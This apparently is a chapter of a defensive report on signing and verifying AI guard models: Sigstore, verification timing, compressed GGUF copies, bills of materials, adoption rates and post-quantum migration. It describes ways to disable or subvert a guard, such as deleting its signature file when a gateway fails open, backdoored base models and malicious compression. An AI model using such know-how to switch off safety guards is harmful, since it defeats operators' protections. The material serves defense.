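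Sigstore, an open-source signing service, replaces a long-lived signing key with an identity the publisher already has, such as an account or an automated build job. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the publisher proves this identity and receives a certificate that lasts long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires because the publisher distributes proof of the log entry with the model.

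| | Long-lived key | Sigstore |
|---|---|---|
| What the publisher must protect | A private key, for years | An account or build system |
| What the operator must know | The right public key or certificate | The right identity, and the login service that confirms it |
| What a thief can do | Sign until operators reject the key | Sign for as long as the thief can use the identity |
| Where misuse may appear | Only in the publisher's own records | In the public log |

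The log lets a company find unauthorised signatures made in its name, including those made by a dishonest employee. But someone at the company has to watch the log, and an entry appears only after the signing.

Sigstore also moves part of the risk from keys to accounts and build systems. PyPI's *Security model* warns that a weakness in an automated publishing job can be equivalent to a stolen credential. In the `guardrails-ai` attack, the malicious version could have carried a valid signature if the jobs the thief started had been able to sign releases.

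A server without internet access cannot consult Sigstore's public service. Kliukovkin, an independent researcher, recommends ordinary keys or certificates for such servers in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). With certificates, however, every machine has to learn when an issuer is no longer trustworthy. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Package Management*, relays a report that GitHub's public macOS build machines still accepted certificates from compromised issuers after one supplier had released a fix. The machines had automatic updates for that supplier's software turned off.

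### When to sign and when to verify

CoSAI advises producers to sign models as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. A signature made at the end of training would expose the change, but one made only at publication would cover the altered files. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue just before publishing them, which protects them from then on. CoSAI considers signing at both points worthwhile.

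Consumers should verify a model after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it. Kliukovkin measured what the hashing costs when a server downloads a model from a local store:

| Size of the model files | Plain download | Hashing during the download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds |
| 140 GB | 2,220 seconds | 2,220 seconds | 3,407 seconds |

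The time verification takes is not a good reason to skip it. Hashing a model during the download adds almost no time, and a separate check afterwards adds only 13 seconds for 14 gigabytes, which is larger than many guard models. These figures exclude the signature check, which takes about the same time for a model of any size.

A missing signature has to count as a failure, because anyone who controls the storage can delete the signature file. Kliukovkin proposes that the server also refuse to start the model if the verification program crashes or can't reach a service it needs. The proposal's warning-only mode is meant for migrating existing systems and gives no protection.

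If a guard model won't load without a valid signature and the gateway fails open, someone can switch off the guard by deleting its signature file. The operator should keep the last verified revision running until its replacement passes verification, and set the gateway to fail closed.

Files can also change after the check but before the server loads them. Nesbitt describes a flaw, now fixed, in the Debian operating system's package installer, APT, that let an attacker on the network path replace a package after APT had verified it. A guard's operator can reduce this risk by putting the verified files in a folder that the guard can read and no other process can write to.

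### Fine-tuned and compressed guards

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the base model's signature no longer matches them. A developer who builds a guard on a signed base model should verify the base, train the guard, and sign the result with a new key or identity. The signed claim for the guard should include the hash of the base model's manifest. If someone later finds a backdoor in the base, operators can search these claims to find every guard built on it.

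CoSAI places such linked signatures at the second of its three maturity levels, above signing files alone. The top level adds detailed records of how a model was made and automatic rules about which models a company may run. In September 2025 the OpenSSF signing library did not yet support signed provenance claims, although its developers planned to add them. A chain of signatures also stops at the first supplier who doesn't sign. For example, if Google had not signed the Gemma model that NVIDIA's guard is built on, NVIDIA could record which files it used but not prove that they came from Google.

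*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that current methods measure a whole model again after even a small update, and that the work grows quickly when several companies contribute. This is a serious burden for models of hundreds of gigabytes, but most guards are far smaller and can be hashed again in seconds.

Compressed copies are harder to verify. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a signature on the full-size weights does not cover the compressed GGUF copies that many people run. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it, and an altered copy can have an equally valid signature. To confirm that a copy came from the original weights, an outsider has to repeat the compression and get exactly the same file.

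Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 and found 198 that contained model files. They calculated the share whose published records were complete enough to repeat the compression:

repositories with complete records / repositories examined = 0 / 198

None of the repositories recorded the build environment, such as the compiler and processor type, and the GGUF format has no field for it. Only 19 model descriptions named the version of the compression software. The full-size weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the 198 models, so missing records are the main obstacle to reproducing most of them.

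A small trial by Liu and Tsai supports this. Using only the published information, they reproduced one of eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. They then added two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of the precision used for each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight files came out identical on one common type of processor. In a test on one model, the compiler setting had no measurable effect on quality. Publishers also need to include the calibration file that some compressed copies depend on. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, it differed slightly and changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

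Even an exact match verifies only the compression step. If the full-size model was malicious, or someone designed it to misbehave once compressed, compressing it without tampering still produces a malicious guard. For an operator who needs a small guard, the simplest option is to verify the publisher's signed weights, compress them in-house, and sign the result. The compressed guard then needs testing like any other new revision.

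### Bills of materials and build records

A bill of materials is a list of what a product contains. Two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, were first used for ordinary software and now have versions for AI. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), the AI versions can list models, datasets, frameworks and settings. If a flaw is found in the Transformers library, a company with a bill of materials for each of its guards can look up which ones use the affected version.

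A bill of materials doesn't show how the parts are put together. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that it may name the AI model used in a project without recording which change the model made or whether a person reviewed it. Build provenance covers more of the process, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for it. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record includes who or what ran the build, the instructions and parameters, the environment, and the hashes of the components.

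| Record | Question it can answer about a guard | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed manifest | Are these the files that the publisher signed? | How did the publisher make them? |
| Bill of materials | Does the guard contain a part with a known flaw? | Who added the part, and did anyone review it? |
| SLSA build provenance | Which system built this file, and from what? | Were the inputs trustworthy? |

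None of these records shows which site delivered the files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) gives the example of a package that its author signs once and uploads to two registries. The signatures are identical, so they don't reveal which registry a user's copy came from. This rarely matters if the file is genuine, but it can slow an investigation.

Steindler reports that build provenance was useful in the response to the December 2024 compromise of the Ultralytics package on PyPI, because it links a package to an exact version of the source code and to its build logs. Investigators can then look for the step where the malicious code got in.

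Provenance records for models are often too incomplete to trace a model's origins. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Only 29.6% named a base model in the field meant for it, and 7.1% named a training dataset. Models trained from scratch have no base model to name, but nearly every model has training data. These fields are also unsigned statements by the publisher, so a tool that builds a bill of materials from them should mark which entries it confirmed and which it only copied. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes one tool that separates declared, inferred and unresolved entries.

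### Adoption

OpenSSF's signing library reached version 1.0 on 4 April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). A month earlier, NVIDIA had begun signing all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that these models carry a "Signed" badge and anyone can check them with free tools. An operator who gets NVIDIA's guard from Hugging Face should look for a signature in NGC that covers the same files.

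Google's Kaggle prototyped a more automatic approach, described in OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025). Authors uploaded models as usual, and the site signed each one using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Authors had nothing new to learn, which probably matters more for adoption than any detail of the format. But because Kaggle signs the model at upload, the signature cannot be used to detect earlier changes, and an attacker who takes over an author's account can upload a model and have it signed with the author's identity.

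Hugging Face offers a more limited kind of signature. Its *Signing commits with GPG* explains that publishers can sign their commits with a personal key, and the site shows a "Verified" badge if the key matches one registered in their account. Signing is optional, and someone who takes over the account might be able to register another key. Checking the signature outside the website has also been difficult. In an older forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asks where to find other people's public keys, and the reply is that Hugging Face has no such feature.

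In June 2026 Hugging Face began letting users publish models from automated build systems without storing an access token (*Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026). This removes one kind of credential that attackers steal, but it does not sign the model. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) lists five changes from 28 May to 30 June, and none of them adds model signatures. According to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. NVIDIA already signs its own catalogue, but it is unclear whether this practice will spread to the hub.

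#### How many people sign and verify

There seem to be no published figures for how many guard models are signed, or how often operators check the signatures. Ordinary software gives a rough comparison. *Claimed or Attested* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits to source code. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) checked a smaller sample and found correct signatures on a third of all commits, but on only 9.65% of those that users had pushed themselves. GitHub automatically signs commits made through its website, which explains some of the difference and suggests that Kaggle's approach could raise the rate for models too.

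Verification may be rarer still. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) examined 9,659 changes that AI coding agents had made to files that build and release software. Only 23 (0.24%) mentioned a tool for verifying signatures, and none of those 23 removed the check. Some of these projects may verify signatures elsewhere, so the figure isn't the share of projects that verify them. But it fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that code rarely checks where a model came from. Kliukovkin wrote in July 2026 that enforcing model signatures when a server downloads a model was still a manual task.

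### Can signing remove the risk of a dishonest distributor?

CoSAI claims that with signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model is "completely eliminated". Google (2025) more cautiously expects signatures to prevent most ways of compromising a model, provided that the producer signs during training and everyone verifies the signature before each use.

CoSAI's claim is correct only if the producer signs the model before the distributor receives it and the operator checks the signature. In Kaggle's prototype, Kaggle is the distributor, but it also runs the signing process and confirms the author's identity, so the signature gives little protection against Kaggle itself. An operator who relies on a badge on the distributor's own page is trusting the distributor to report honestly on itself.

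The operator must know which identity to expect and learn it from somewhere other than the distributor. NVIDIA's instructions have users download the certificate from the same NGC service that supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the service could send a fake model and a matching certificate. An operator can avoid this by saving the certificate in advance and investigating any change to it.

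PyPI's *Security model* describes a similar approach for packages. A user can trust the first identity that signs a project, then treat a different signer or a missing signature as a warning. The first download is still a risk. Publishers sometimes change their build systems for good reasons, so a warning is a reason to ask the publisher.

Kliukovkin points out that a dishonest distributor could deliver an older model with a valid signature. To prevent this, the operator must pin the exact revision. The signature check can also require the expected model name and version.

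The following table applies these conditions to the kinds of attack covered earlier.

| Attack | Would checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| Lookalike publisher | Yes, if the real publisher signs and the operator knows its identity |
| Reused account name | Yes, if the operator recorded who signed the earlier files |
| Stolen publishing credentials | Only if the thief cannot also sign |
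| Breached hub | Yes, if the publisher signed before uploading and the operator got the key or identity elsewhere |
| Backdoor or poisoned data before signing | No |

Signing would have done little to protect most victims of the fake Privacy Filter, because people who run a stranger's script without checking the account name are unlikely to check a signature. Signing is more useful to a company that automatically checks the signature on every download.

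If a guard with a valid signature turns out to be unsafe, the signature identifies the account or key used to sign it and gives other operators an exact list of files to look for. But the signature is not evidence that the guard is safe. An operator who skips testing because a guard has a trusted company's signature is more exposed to a hijacked publisher than one who tests every revision.

### Changing signature algorithms

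A signature scheme is secure only as long as nobody can work out how to produce a valid signature without the private key. If someone finds a mathematical shortcut, they can forge a publisher's signature without breaking into its systems, and the forgery will pass verification.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithms in their joint statement, so operators cannot tell whether the findings affect model signatures. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, which rely on different mathematics.

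The US government has called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, and the National Security Agency has laid out steps for it. Anthropic and OpenAI support the call and plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

A signing system tied to one algorithm can't make such a move quickly. Publishers need to be able to add a signature made with a new algorithm while the old one is still in use, and operators need software that can check both. After a set date, the software should reject models that have only the old signature, since an attacker would otherwise keep forging it. OpenSSF's format accepts several kinds of keys and certificates, which should make the change easier. But an operator should check which algorithms its verification software supports, because a choice of key types does not guarantee a post-quantum option.

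Guards that are already in use need new signatures too. A publisher that has closed or lost interest will not provide them, so the operator may have to sign the approved copy in its own mirror. It is best to do this before the old algorithm fails, while the publisher's signature is still good evidence that the copy is genuine. The hashes an operator saved when it first approved a guard do not depend on the signature algorithm, so they remain a reliable check as long as the hash function is sound and nobody has tampered with them.
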